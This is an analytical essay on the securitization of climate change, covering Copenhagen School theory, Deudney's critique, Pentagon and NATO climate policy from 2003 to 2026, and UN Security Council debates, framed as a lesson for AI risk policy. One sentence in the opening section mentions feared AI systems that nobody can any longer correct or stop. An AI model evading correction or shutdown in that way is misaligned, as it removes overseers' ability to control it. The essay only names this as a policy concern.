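# Climate change as a security issue: what the framing changed, and what that suggests for AI catastrophe

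## What it means to treat climate change as a security issue

Governments have mostly handled climate change through their environment and energy ministries, using treaties, taxes, subsidies and regulations. Since about 2003, defence ministries, border agencies and NATO have also taken it up, as has the United Nations Security Council, which can authorise sanctions and the use of force. Officials in these institutions describe rising seas, failed harvests and migration as threats to security. Many of them call climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it worsens existing causes of conflict and instability.

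Angela Oels, in *From 'Securitization' of Climate Change to 'Climatization' of the Security Field* (2012), traces the language of climate security to the late 1980s, before the UN climate convention of 1992, and finds that it then dropped off the agenda until 2003. Environmental organisations were among the first to use it, in the hope of reducing emissions. Scholars still dispute whether it has helped to do so or has drawn money and attention toward armies, borders and rival states. Since 2023 the dispute has mattered outside climate policy too, because governments have begun to describe advanced artificial intelligence as a security matter. People who fear an AI catastrophe, such as systems that nobody can any longer correct or stop, have to decide whether they want the security label, as environmentalists did a generation ago.

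### Securitization

The usual theory for studying such language comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, a group now known as the Copenhagen School. They asked what turns a problem into a security problem. Danger alone does not explain it. *Key Concept* (2025), Critical Legal Thinking's introduction to the theory, points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments went to war and suspended civil rights over terrorism.

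In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver proposed that security is a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for an utterance that performs an action, such as saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver argued that when state representatives call a development a security matter, they move it out of ordinary politics and claim a right to use whatever means will stop it. But a government that has staked its survival on blocking something loses authority if it fails. Wæver noted that small states often avoid the word "security" for problems they can do nothing about, as Finland did with the Soviet Union.

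In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a method in their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They define securitization as the process by which an issue gains acceptance as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. An analyst looks for a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general. The speaker names a referent object, the thing under threat that has a legitimate claim to survive. This is often a state, but Critical Legal Thinking also lists an industry, a nation's identity, a single species and the planet's climate. The speaker addresses an audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite. If the audience believes the speaker, extraordinary measures become possible, meaning actions that the normal rules would not have allowed. Until the audience accepts the claim, the speaker has made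 only a securitizing move, and some scholars hold that climate change never gained that acceptance.

In 1995 Wæver gave the audience much less weight, writing that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so"; by 1998 the audience could, in effect, reject the claim. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, still considers the framework too narrow because it concentrates on what dominant actors say and the moment at which they say it. That criticism has some force for climate change, where much of the activity consists of planning documents, budget lines and training exercises spread over many years rather than a single speech.

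Wæver's own example was communist Eastern Europe. The rulers were the speakers, and the referent object was the political order, whose survival they treated as identical with their own. They treated dissent and contact with the West as security matters, so the state could respond with repression and, in extreme cases, with its allies' tanks. West Germany's policy of détente accepted the borders and regimes of the East, which took away some of the rulers' excuses for calling everything a threat. In 1989 the speech act stopped working because the elites themselves no longer believed in it, and no one issued the call to order.

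Wæver drew a slogan from this, "less security, more politics!" The security label gives more power to the already powerful, who can easily use it for their own purposes, and it cuts short the debate and bargaining through which a society might find a better answer. He called the return of an issue to ordinary politics desecuritization, and he generally preferred it, though he allowed that securitization may at times seem necessary. Rita Floyd goes further in *Symposium introduction*, starting from the observation that extraordinary measures are at least sometimes morally permissible, for example against a widespread and highly lethal infectious disease. Other critics say the same of the climate crisis. The two sides disagree largely about whether ordinary politics can cut emissions in time. If it can, emergency powers do needless harm, but if it cannot, preferring ordinary politics comes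 close to choosing failure.

Some scholars also distinguish between fighting a threat, which implies an enemy and a victory, and managing a risk, which means forecasting and taking precautions indefinitely.

### A state, its people or humanity

The choice of referent object determines whose safety counts, and so which measures look sensible. Climate policy has two broad kinds. Mitigation reduces the cause of climate change by cutting emissions or absorbing greenhouse gases, as when a utility replaces a coal-fired power station with a wind farm. Adaptation prepares for and limits the damage that happens anyway, as when a navy raises the sea wall around a base.

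If a country would suffer one fiftieth of the world's climate damage and its government cares only about its own territory, a wind farm costs it the full price but brings it only a fiftieth of the climate benefit, whereas it keeps nearly all the benefit of a sea wall. National securitization, which treats the state as the thing to protect, therefore favors adaptation over cutting emissions, even if everyone involved takes the science seriously. The law professor Craig Martin makes this objection, and in *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) he adds that a national framing encourages governments to treat the problem as a contest and to arm themselves against the dangers other states pose in a hotter world, when they ought to be coordinating with those states.

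The human security approach aims to protect individuals' lives and livelihoods. Oels draws on writers who define human security as people's capacity to cope with stresses on their needs, rights and values, and who recommend sustainable development because it makes poor communities less vulnerable to drought or flood. Few object to this approach, but it is mostly a way of adapting to climate change. Oels also finds that since the attacks of September 2001, governments in the rich North have tended to act on insecurity in the South only where it affected their own homeland security.

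Taking humanity as the referent object would remove the free-rider problem, at least in theory, because everyone's share of the benefit would then count. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver called securitization above the level of the state "macrosecuritization". They conceded that their school had concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because these so readily see each other as threats and partly because it is hard to find an audience for claims about the whole system. The second reason is harder to get around, because a president who declares the nation in danger can turn to a legislature and an electorate, but no body with comparable authority exists to accept or reject a claim made in the name of humanity. States would also still have to take the extraordinary measures, one at a time.

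Martin nonetheless wants this frame, which he calls global security. He reasons that security objectives tend to take priority when money and effort are allocated, and that it would be foolish to give up that advantage just because armies have traditionally had it. Sears (2020) proposed the broader idea of "existential security", centered on the survival of humankind, and later developed a theory of why great powers fail to act on existential threats.

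The theory also allows for speakers who oppose climate action. *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* (McLaren and Corry, 2023) describes an argument in which climate policy is the threat and a way of life that depends on fossil fuels needs defending.

### Deudney's warning

The first big argument over environmental security took place as the Cold War was ending. In the spring of 1989 Jessica Tuchman Mathews, in *Foreign Affairs*, and Norman Myers, in *Foreign Policy*, both argued for counting environmental damage as a security threat. Buzan, whom Wæver quotes, saw enormous mobilising power in the idea of national security, and thought the label useful for signalling danger and setting priorities. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports Marc Levy's view that the advocates wanted to whip up support for environmental protection, and that an alarmed public might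 push policymakers into chasing the wrong enemies. Wæver observed that after 1989 the security establishment embraced the new threats partly to stay relevant and to keep its analysts in work.

Daniel Deudney, then at Princeton, replied in the winter of 1990 with "The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security" in the journal *Millennium*, and published a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the next year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looked back on the debate in *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) and used Mathews and Deudney to represent the two sides.

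Deudney thought that violence and environmental damage have almost nothing in common. Disease and accidents also kill people, but nobody calls them security threats, and the term would lose its meaning if it covered every cause of harm. Attackers intend the harm they do, while pollution is a side effect of other activities. Pollution also spreads regardless of borders, and those who cause it often live in the same country as those who suffer from it.

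His most practical point was that armed forces are poorly suited to environmental repair. They are secretive, hierarchical and centralised, they rely on expensive specialised equipment, and they train their staff to kill and destroy. Environmental repair requires changes in house-building, farming, waste treatment and factory design, and so in what almost everyone does every day. Soldiers have little influence over these causes of the problem.

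He also distrusted the urgency that advocates hoped the security framing would bring. People will make great sacrifices in a crisis, but they expect it to end, and a public that alternates between alarm and indifference will not keep up new habits for decades. Crash programmes are often badly designed, and he cited the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, including its synthetic-fuel schemes and complicated price controls. Nationalism also depends on a division between "us" and "them". He suggested that Americans who thought of deforestation as a security threat might worry more about Brazil's forests than about restoring their own.

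That last example is an early case of what one can call redirection, in which a framing raises attention to a risk but shifts effort from its cause to its consequences or to rivals. Deudney considered wars over water or pollution improbable, because trade supplies resources more cheaply than conquest and because rivals who share a river could destroy each other's dams. But he thought the framing could make such wars more likely, since governments that expected them might start them.

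Deudney's claim that polluters and victims are compatriots fits a dirty river better than climate change, because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted. But that does little to support military involvement, since, as he also noted, any state industrialised enough to be a major source of such a problem is a poor target for coercion. A more serious limit is that he was forecasting. Congress had only just adopted Senator Sam Nunn's $200 million plan to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research, and there was hardly any record to examine.

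The Copenhagen scholars reached a similar view. Wæver asked whether environmental security made sense, answered "no", and cited Deudney in support. Buzan saw some merit in the label but leaned toward treating the environment as an economic matter. He expected more from making producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs than from "arming the state with emergency powers derived from an analogy with war".

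### Four questions for each case

There is now a record of more than twenty years against which to check the hopes and the warnings. Four questions make its very different episodes comparable:

1. What did the speakers set out to protect?
2. Which institution took up the problem?
3. What did it do, and what did it pay for?
4. Did emission cuts change, compared with what would probably have happened anyway?

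A researcher can answer most of this from speeches, mandates and budgets. The effect on emissions is harder to establish. Estimates of national carbon dioxide output from fossil fuels are fairly good, but they have to be compared with what emissions would have been without the security framing. For example, a hypothetical country might emit 500 million tonnes a year when its defence ministry declares climate change a threat, and 400 million ten years later. If cheap gas was already replacing coal in its power stations and would have brought emissions down to 410 million, the declaration can account for at most 10 million tonnes of the fall. If emissions would otherwise have risen, it might account for much more. Analysts have to use economic growth, fuel prices, the cost of new technology and the movement of factories abroad to estimate what would have happened without the declaration, and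 reasonable estimates differ.

Governments' existing climate commitments also influence whether they adopt security language. According to Oels, Germany and Britain commissioned studies of climate change as a security issue to support the case they were already making for strong action in the climate negotiations. If emissions in such a country then fall, the same prior commitment may explain both the security language and the cuts. Statistics could also miss real effects of security language. A security argument might prevent the repeal of a climate law, which would appear as no change, or help win a subsidy whose effects come fifteen years later.

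Similarly, an army that spends money on flood defences has redirected effort only if that money, or the political attention that came with it, would otherwise have gone into cutting emissions. Often it would have gone to other military uses. Without a controlled experiment, the most useful evidence of redirection is the order of events, the reasons officials gave at the time, and emissions trends in similar countries whose governments did not describe climate change as a security issue.

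## The American military and NATO, 2003 to 2026

One of the first systematic studies of climate change as a military problem came from a business consultancy, Global Business Network. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small unit that studies long-term threats, hired it to explore what a sudden change of climate would mean for the United States. Schwartz and Randall (2003), in *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario*, imagined that meltwater would dilute the salty North Atlantic until, after 2010, the current that carries warmth to Europe collapsed. Temperatures in northern Europe would then fall by up to 6 degrees Fahrenheit, and drought would last most of a decade in important farming regions. Rich countries would seal themselves off while hungry ones fought for food, water and energy. By 2020, the Department of Defense would be managing refugees from the Caribbean and Europe. Schwartz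 and Randall stressed that this was not the most likely future and that the scientists they had interviewed thought it extreme.

None of Schwartz and Randall's seven recommendations was about cutting emissions. They wanted better models of the climate and of its effects on societies, measures of each country's vulnerability, secure supplies of food and water, teams to rehearse responses to mass migration and epidemics, and studies of local effects. They also wanted research into geoengineering, which in a cooling scenario meant releasing gases such as hydrofluorocarbons to warm the planet. Elsewhere they called emission controls worthwhile, but they thought abrupt change would probably come whatever people did, which would have given a defence planner who agreed with them little reason to burn less fuel.

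About a year later someone leaked the study to the London *Observer*. Nils Gilman, who worked at GBN from 2007 to 2013, recalls in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Guns of Warming* that readers took it as evidence that the Pentagon was serious about a danger the Bush White House still denied. That impression lasted, although a sudden cooling in the near future looks unlikely in current climate models.

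### From the retired generals to the adaptation plans

CNA (2007), a study by a nonprofit that researches national security, popularised the phrase "threat multiplier". Its panel of retired admirals and generals was led by Gordon Sullivan, a former chief of staff of the US Army. The panel concluded that climate change would worsen already poor living standards in parts of Asia, Africa and the Middle East, that weak governments there might fail, and that the United States would have to send forces more often.

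The retired officers did want the United States to set long-term targets for reducing greenhouse gases and to become a more constructive partner in international efforts to stabilise the climate. Sullivan compared the task with the Cold War, when the country spent billions to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. The officers also recommended helping poorer countries cope with climate damage. Their remaining three recommendations concerned defence planning. Officials should write climate change into the national security strategies, survey bases for exposure to rising seas and storms, and reduce the fuel that combat forces need. The panel mentioned lower emissions as an added benefit of saving fuel.

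The Pentagon could act on the planning recommendations with its own staff and budget, but only the president and Congress could adopt national emission targets. It began acting on them in the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, the strategy document it then published every four years. According to *National Security Goes Green* (2010), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, earlier reviews had not treated the environment as a major concern, and the 2010 review spent three of its 105 pages on climate change.

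The Department of Defense's *2014 Climate Change Adaptation Roadmap* distinguishes adaptation from mitigation on its first page and then covers only adaptation. Its three goals were to assess the effects of climate change on the department, include those effects in planning, and work with outside partners. For emissions, a footnote refers readers to a separate sustainability plan. Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, wrote in the foreword that a survey of more than 7,000 bases and other sites was nearly complete. He gave the example of Hampton Roads in Virginia, the largest concentration of American military sites, which already flooded repeatedly and where planners expected the sea to rise another 1.5 feet within 20 to 50 years.

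After the presidency changed in 2017, a Congress with Republican majorities still declared climate change "a direct threat to the national security of the United States" in its defence law for fiscal year 2018, and told the Pentagon to prepare for its effects. The provision concerned readiness and base planning, so legislators could support it without supporting any limit on fossil fuels.

President Biden made climate change a higher priority in January 2021 with an executive order that required a Climate Risk Analysis. The Department of Defense (2021) sent the analysis to the National Security Council in October, with a foreword in which Secretary Lloyd Austin called climate change an existential threat. The department promised to include climate change in the National Defense Strategy, contingency plans, budget guidance and war games. Its examples for the war games include aircraft that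 carry less in hot air, ships that refuel in rougher seas, and embassy evacuations during conflicts worsened by climate change. It also warned that competitors such as China might exploit climate damage to gain influence. It expected civilian agencies to lead much of the government's response, with the military often in a supporting role.

By the time of its adaptation plan for 2024 to 2027, the Department of Defense (2024) was presenting adaptation and mitigation side by side. Mitigation included net-zero bases and vehicle fleets, carbon-free electricity, lower fuel use in operations, and offsets for remaining emissions. The case for adaptation had also become more concrete. Rebuilding cost $3 billion at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina after Hurricane Florence and $3.7 billion at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida after Hurricane Michael. Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska needed $1 billion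 after floods in 2019, and the installations on Guam needed more than $3.5 billion after a typhoon in 2023.

### What the Pentagon paid for

Under Biden, the Pentagon began to itemise its climate spending for Congress. *Unpacking the Pentagon's $3.1 Billion Climate Request* (Conger, 2022), by a former senior Pentagon official, breaks down the request for fiscal year 2023. The Department of Defense's *Enhancing Combat Capability* (2023) gives the figures for fiscal year 2024.

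| Purpose | Request for fiscal 2023 | Request for fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bases and other installations | $2.0 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Research and technology | $807 million | $1.32 billion |
| Fuel use in operations | $247 million | $106 million |
| Exercises, war games, disaster relief | $28 million | $55 million |
| Total | $3.1 billion | $5.13 billion |

The climate items came to about 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2024, which was $842 billion according to *FY2024 Defense Budget Request*, an overview for Congress (Keys and McGarry, 2023).

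Some of this money would have reduced emissions. In the 2024 request, the categories for efficient buildings, microgrids, renewable power, energy contracts and electric-vehicle charging add up to about $2.4 billion, a little under half of the total. But the department would have spent much of that anyway. Most of the $654.5 million for energy contracts went to companies that upgrade the heating and power systems of bases and are repaid from the savings. Officials said that without these projects, utility bills would have been higher by at least the same amount. The category for microgrids and efficient buildings included $127 million for a water treatment plant at the Marine base in Quantico, $70 million to design a maintenance depot for F-35 fighters, and two child development centres. The department presented the depot and the childcare buildings as trials of net-zero construction.

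Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee accused the Pentagon of passing off routine infrastructure work, long-standing legal obligations and even cold-weather exercises with other countries as climate measures. In their report on the 2024 budget, excerpted by the climate politics website Hill Heat (2023), they called this disingenuous and recommended a cut of $714.8 million. Gilman, who wanted far more climate action than they did, similarly complained that the Pentagon attached the climate label to things it was already committed to.

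### The Pentagon's own emissions

Congress also required the Pentagon to plan for lower emissions, and in April 2023 the Department of Defense (2023) published its first department-wide plan. It covers emissions from the fuel the department burns and from the electricity and heat it buys, measured in millions of metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights each greenhouse gas by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide.

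| Fiscal year | Operations | Installations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 50.4 | 26.9 | 77.2 |
| 2011 | 48.8 | 25.7 | 74.4 |
| 2013 | 39.5 | 24.1 | 63.6 |
| 2017 | 37.1 | 21.3 | 58.4 |
| 2021 | 31.9 | 18.8 | 50.6 |

The department's emissions fell 34 percent in 13 years. About 70 percent of that fall came from operations, and officials attribute the operational part largely to the winding down of combat in Iraq and Afghanistan and to the cancellation of group training during the COVID pandemic. The timing supports them. Half of the fall in operational emissions came between fiscal years 2011 and 2013, as American troops left Iraq and before Hagel published his roadmap. Emissions kept falling during Donald Trump's first term, even though, according to Gilman, the department wrote in its 2020 sustainability plan that "DoD does not have any initiatives to reduce GHG" (greenhouse gases).

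The trend is also much older than the language of climate security. According to the University of Utah, the American military's energy use has fallen by more than half since 1975, while annual spending, adjusted for inflation, rose from $464 billion to $812 billion. Researchers there attribute the drop in energy use to more efficient equipment and the base closures of the 1990s.

Emissions from American military installations fell by 8.1 million tons between 2008 and 2021. Efficient buildings and renewable power explain some of this decline. The security framing may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because presidents had been setting efficiency goals for all federal agencies since the mid-2000s. Even the whole reduction equals less than 0.2 percent of American emissions.

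In December 2021 President Biden ordered the federal government to buy only carbon-free electricity by 2030 and to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. The order, as Gilman quotes it, exempted any activity "related to national security, combat, intelligence, or military training". GAO's *Environmental Sustainability* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, says the government's standard accounts put the Pentagon's emissions at 18.8 million tons in fiscal year 2021 and left out another 31.9 million tons from combat support, tactical operations and the training for them. If the exemption covered everything the accounts left out, the net-zero goal did not apply to 63 percent of the department's emissions.

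Gilman goes too far in concluding that the federal net-zero goals "mean almost nothing at all", because the remaining 18.8 million tons were still more than half of what the government counted for all its agencies together. The GAO auditors found officials hiring engineers and contract specialists to meet the goals, though the department had not worked out how many people it needed. The Air Force also aimed to halve the emissions of its installations from 2008 levels by fiscal 2033 and bring them to net zero by 2046, according to Air Force Times' *Blended wing tanker, nuke reactors, electric cars in USAF climate plan* (2022). Those targets applied to installations, but jet fuel alone accounts for half of the Pentagon's emissions.

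### NATO and the world's armed forces

In June 2021 NATO's leaders endorsed a Climate Change and Security Action Plan, which American defence officials had worked closely with their allies to develop. The plan covers awareness, adaptation, mitigation and outreach. On mitigation, NATO promised to develop a method for measuring military emissions and let each member choose whether to set a reduction goal. In 2022 Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general, announced a target of net zero by 2050 for NATO's own facilities and equipment. The target did not bind the national armed forces, which make up nearly all of the alliance's strength. By 2026 the Trump administration had dropped climate change from American defence planning, and the plan had lost its most powerful sponsor. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's leaders promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 percent of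 national income and left climate change out of their declaration. Larger forces will tend to emit more unless their new equipment burns much less fuel.

Nobody knows exactly how much the world's militaries emit, because most governments publish little about it. Gilman's best estimate is about 6 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions, or roughly 3 billion tons a year. That is some sixty times what the Pentagon reports for itself, so the estimate almost certainly includes the manufacture of weapons and other supplies, which the Pentagon's total leaves out. The Pentagon's direct emissions are about 1 percent of American emissions. Armed forces could therefore make a real but small contribution by cutting their own emissions. Those who hoped that a security framing would slow climate change needed it to influence energy policy for the whole economy.

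### What Gilman hoped for

Gilman had hoped for just that. He wrote reports for American agencies on how drought might break up states such as Yemen and how rising seas might disable bases. In 2011 he, Schwartz and Randall wrote that the question was "no longer whether to securitize the climate change debate, but how". He and his colleagues believed that civilian government was failing, and that the military and intelligence agencies, which had money and respect, might take on the problem if someone presented it as a security risk. He compares this to forum shopping, in which lawyers look for the court most likely to rule in their client's favour.

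He now thinks officials accepted that climate change threatened security but ignored GBN's conclusion. He says GBN always urged a national strategy to reduce emissions so that the security threats would not arise. The Pentagon instead used climate change as "the basis for demanding more, rather than for acting differently". His main evidence is the Climate Risk Analysis of 2021. He finds that nearly every concern in it, from combat effectiveness to evacuation and supply lines, was a military priority long before anyone worried about the climate. The only new element he found was a plan to eventually include the social cost of greenhouse gases in some cost-benefit decisions.

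Gilman argues that a defence establishment that believed its own description of climate change as "existential" would cut its emissions first and negotiate treaties to shrink whole armed forces. It would seek shared emission targets with China instead of stoking rivalry, and give up some other ambitions, such as dominance in space. He applies the same test to civilians, accusing the American left of using the climate to promote social programmes it wanted anyway.

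Part of this account does not fit the documents. GBN's first and best-known study did not recommend emission cuts, so officials who took adaptation as its message read it correctly. The later CNA panel is a better example of a call for mitigation that the Pentagon could acknowledge but leave to others. The budget figures support Gilman's claim that officials put the climate label on existing plans, but his charge that the framing enriched the military is hard to support. The department did not need climate change to justify its $842 billion budget, and the climate request was only 0.6 percent of that, some of it for utility payments and childcare.

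There is little sign that these requests redirected money from emission cuts, because the money would most likely have gone to other military uses if nobody had called climate change a threat. Advocates did spend years persuading generals, however, and some of that effort might otherwise have gone into a carbon tax or a clean electricity law, although the Congresses of those years showed little interest in either.

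### Was adaptation the military's proper job?

Defence officials had a fairly good answer to critics like Gilman. A military exists to fight and to help in emergencies, and it cannot do either from a flooded base. Rebuilding after four disasters between 2018 and 2023 cost the Pentagon more than $11 billion, about twice its entire climate budget request for 2024. Civilian agencies regulate power stations and cars, and few people who value civilian government would want generals to do so. On this view, the Pentagon did nothing wrong and behaved much as Deudney would have expected of soldiers.

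Some emission cuts also followed from military needs. Over ten years private companies invested $5.5 billion in energy improvements on American bases, and by law each project had to pay for itself in savings. Fuel matters even more in war. In Aviation Week's *How The U.S. Military Is Addressing Climate Change*, Roberto Guerrero, then the Air Force's senior official for operational energy, recalled a 2018 war game set in the Pacific in which planners had to cancel many missions for lack of fuel. He wanted the service to think about fuel "not for greenhouse and gas emissions' sake" but because an F-35 cannot take off without it. The Department of the Air Force's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) reports savings of nearly $95 million that year, after transport and tanker aircraft began to burn less fuel per hour of flight.

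Other programmes moved more slowly. By July 2022 the Pentagon had ordered about 1,400 zero-emission cars and light trucks for a fleet of some 110,000. It had asked for more than twice as many, but suppliers could not deliver them.

This answer defends the Pentagon's reputation better than the advocates' strategy. If armed forces should adapt to climate change and leave mitigation to others, then winning them over would not have led directly to large emission cuts, and the strategy had to work by changing minds in Congress and among voters. Guerrero could also have defended every measure he described on grounds of range and supply lines, without mentioning the climate.

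### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, two months after President Trump declared a national energy emergency, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of mission statements and planning documents to remove references to climate change. His memo, described in Scientific American's *Hegseth Orders Elimination of Climate Defense Planning*, states that such considerations "are unrelated to the Department's mission". Hegseth also announced $800 million in cuts to what he called wasteful spending. Perhaps as much as $100 million of that was for climate-related work, including a project to decarbonise Navy ships and research on how climate conditions fuel unrest in Africa. The African research was close to the original subject of climate security, since it examined whether climate change really is a threat multiplier.

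Hegseth still allowed staff to strengthen bases against extreme weather, assess how weather affects operations, reduce weather-related risks and carry out environmental assessments. Measures that protect the military itself therefore continued under another name, while he cancelled work on the Navy's emissions and on instability abroad.

The National Defense Strategy that the Pentagon released on 23 January 2026 leaves out climate change. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists this among the expected omissions. The strategy ranks homeland defence first, and officials include migration control in that. Austin's staff had been under orders to include climate change in the 2022 strategy.

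The framing lasted through Trump's first term and collapsed in his second. In the first term, his defence secretary, James Mattis, called climate change a challenge that needed a response from the whole government, and Congress had recognised the threat in law. Neither stopped Hegseth, because the Climate Risk Analysis, the adaptation plan and the climate budget exhibits all rested on presidential orders or departmental policy, which a new administration can replace without a vote. The Pentagon's hierarchy had attracted people who wanted fast action, but it also let one official reverse the policy with a memo.

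A different framing might not have lasted longer, since the same administration also left the Paris climate agreement and attacked civilian climate programmes that had never depended on security arguments. But the episode is evidence against the hope that respect for the military would protect climate policy from party politics. Once climate change had become a partisan subject, the military's climate work became a target too, and Hegseth counted it among the "woke" policies he wanted to root out.

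The remaining exceptions are also less secure than they look. Will Rogers, who advised the secretary of the Army on climate under Biden, told reporters that the military designs its buildings to last 50 years and that the climate will be different by then. Hegseth's rules still allow engineers at a coastal base to plan for hurricanes, but if they hesitate to use projections of sea-level rise because these refer to climate change, they may build for past storms. John Conger, the former official who had analysed the 2023 budget, warned that the memo was vague enough for officials to cancel useful programmes that have nothing to do with emissions.

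## The UN Security Council, 2007 to 2026

The Pentagon's climate work depended on one government, so Hegseth could undo it with a memo. The UN Security Council cannot change course so easily, and it has powers that no climate body does. Under the UN Charter its fifteen members can declare a threat to international peace, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, and every UN member must carry out its decisions. The UN climate convention has almost universal membership, but its members decide by consensus. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each government sets its own emission target and faces no penalty for missing it. Buzan and Wæver had doubted that security claims about the whole world could find an audience, and the Council comes closest to being one.

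Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, however, hold permanent seats on the Council and can veto its resolutions. China and the United States are the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and Russia is the fourth largest. The Council could therefore order deep cuts only with the consent of governments that would have to make them. The other ten members serve two-year terms. The presidency rotates every month, and the member holding it can usually call a debate on a subject of its choice, which is how climate change first reached the Council.

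### The debates of 2007 and 2011

Britain used its turns as Council president to hold a debate on climate change in April 2007 and the Council's first debate on artificial intelligence in 2023. Margaret Beckett, the foreign secretary, chaired the 2007 debate. According to the UN Security Council's record of its *5663rd meeting* (2007), she argued that an unstable climate would worsen causes of conflict such as migration and competition for resources. She had been Britain's lead climate negotiator for five years and called herself the last person who would want to undermine the UN climate convention. She hoped governments would make better decisions under the convention once they understood what climate change meant for their security.

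More than fifty delegations spoke, and many objected to the meeting itself. Pakistan, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. China wanted the debate to be an exception, with no outcome document or follow-up, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007). South Africa's ambassador welcomed a British assurance that there would be no outcome. The American representative asked nothing of the Council and described a goal of cutting emissions per unit of economic output by 18 percent over ten years, which the United States could meet even if its total emissions rose.

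The Pacific islands then took the subject to the General Assembly. In June 2009 it passed their resolution asking the secretary-general for a full report on climate change and security, according to Climate Diplomacy, a website on climate and foreign policy. Germany brought the subject back to the Council in July 2011. By then Barack Obama was president, and his ambassador, Susan Rice, attacked the few members who were blocking even a statement. She called the Council's silence toward the threatened countries pathetic and "a dereliction of duty", in remarks reprinted by the Center for Climate & Security (2011), a Washington think tank.

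The members did agree on a presidential statement that day. Such a statement needs the consent of all fifteen and creates no legal obligations. In the text, published in the UN's *Security Council, in Statement, Says ‘Contextual Information’ on Possible Security Implications* (2011), they expressed concern that climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats" to peace. They added that the loss of territory to rising seas might have security implications. Their only request was that the secretary-general include information about climate in his reports where it drove a conflict or hindered the Council's work.

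### What the island states asked for

The island states had wanted much more, and their claim did not depend on anyone going to war. In 2007 Papua New Guinea's ambassador, speaking for eleven Pacific countries, told the Council that a cyclone in 2004 had done damage on Niue equal to 200 years of the island's exports, and that very high tides in Tuvalu and Kiribati had contaminated wells and exposed graves. The people of Lateu, a village in Vanuatu, had moved inland the year before, but many Pacific communities had no higher ground to move to. He considered these dangers as serious as those facing countries threatened by guns and bombs.

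Tuvalu's highest point is four metres above the sea. According to the UN Security Council's record of the afternoon session, its representative said that the Cold War had given way to a "warming war" in which chimney stacks and exhaust pipes were the weapons. Namibia's ambassador compared greenhouse gases to low-intensity chemical warfare and wanted the countries responsible held to account. Deudney had argued that pollution differs from war because nobody intends the harm. These speakers still treated emitters as aggressors, on the grounds that emitters by now knew the harm they were doing to others.

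A national security framing, which treats the state as the thing to protect, usually favours adaptation. Atoll states are the clearest case in which it favours mitigation instead. Their emissions are negligible and sea walls will protect them only for a while, so defending the nation means getting other countries to cut theirs.

Even so, the islands' requests were modest. Micronesia asked the Council to recognise climate change formally as a threat within its mandate, have the secretary-general identify the regions at risk, and keep the matter on its agenda. Papua New Guinea wanted regular reviews to ensure that every country contributed to a solution according to its resources. Tuvalu proposed a resolution calling for a summit of world leaders, and urged the Council to treat environmental decline "as a security issue in itself", whether or not it led to fighting. In 2011 Marcus Stephen,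 the president of Nauru, compared the danger with nuclear proliferation and terrorism, but as a first step he asked only for a special representative and an assessment of what the UN could do.

Bolivia went furthest. It proposed an international tribunal to punish countries that broke their emission commitments, and a Council resolution to cut the world's defence spending by a fifth and use the money against climate change. The Council took up neither idea, but the islands did get the sentence they wanted about lost territory.

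### From Lake Chad to the vote of 2021

After 2011, supporters had more success when they linked climate change to particular conflicts. In March 2017 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2349 on the Lake Chad region, where Nigeria and its neighbours were fighting the jihadist group Boko Haram. Most of the resolution concerned the insurgency and humanitarian aid. In one paragraph, members recognised that climate and ecological change, among other factors, affected the region's stability, and they called on governments and the UN to assess and manage the risks. The Council later used similar wording in texts on other conflicts, including those in Somalia and Mali.

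In 2018 the UN created the Climate Security Mechanism, a small team run jointly by its political, development and environment arms. The UN mission in Somalia gained a climate security adviser, and in 2020 some Council members formed an informal expert group to discuss climate-related security risks in individual countries.

In 2021, Ireland and Niger, both elected members, tried to turn this scattered practice into a general policy. According to the Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, an early version of their resolution invited the secretary-general to consider appointing a special envoy, though some members thought the UN already had enough climate envoys. The final text, the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2021), does not include this proposal. It had 113 sponsors, more than half of the UN's members.

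In the seventeen-paragraph draft, the sponsors asked the secretary-general to make climate risk a central part of the UN's conflict prevention work and to report within two years on how climate change affected security in the countries already on the Council's agenda. They also wanted better data, more advisers like the one in Somalia, and training for peacekeepers within existing budgets. They encouraged missions to consider climate within their current mandates.

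The sponsors did not ask any country to reduce its emissions in any of the seventeen paragraphs. The word "mitigation" appears once, in the preamble, where they acknowledged "the conflict-preventive contributions of early mitigation action". They named the climate convention and the Paris Agreement as the main forums for negotiating the world's response. The closest they came to a demand about pollution was to ask UN missions to manage the environmental impact of their own operations. The Council had not asked any government for cuts in its 2011 statement or the Lake Chad resolution either.

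The Council voted on 13 December 2021, a month after the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Security Council Report (2022), an organisation that follows the Council's work, found that neither Russia nor China had announced its vote beforehand, although Russia seems to have hinted privately that it would use its veto. Twelve members voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Russia's veto defeated the resolution.

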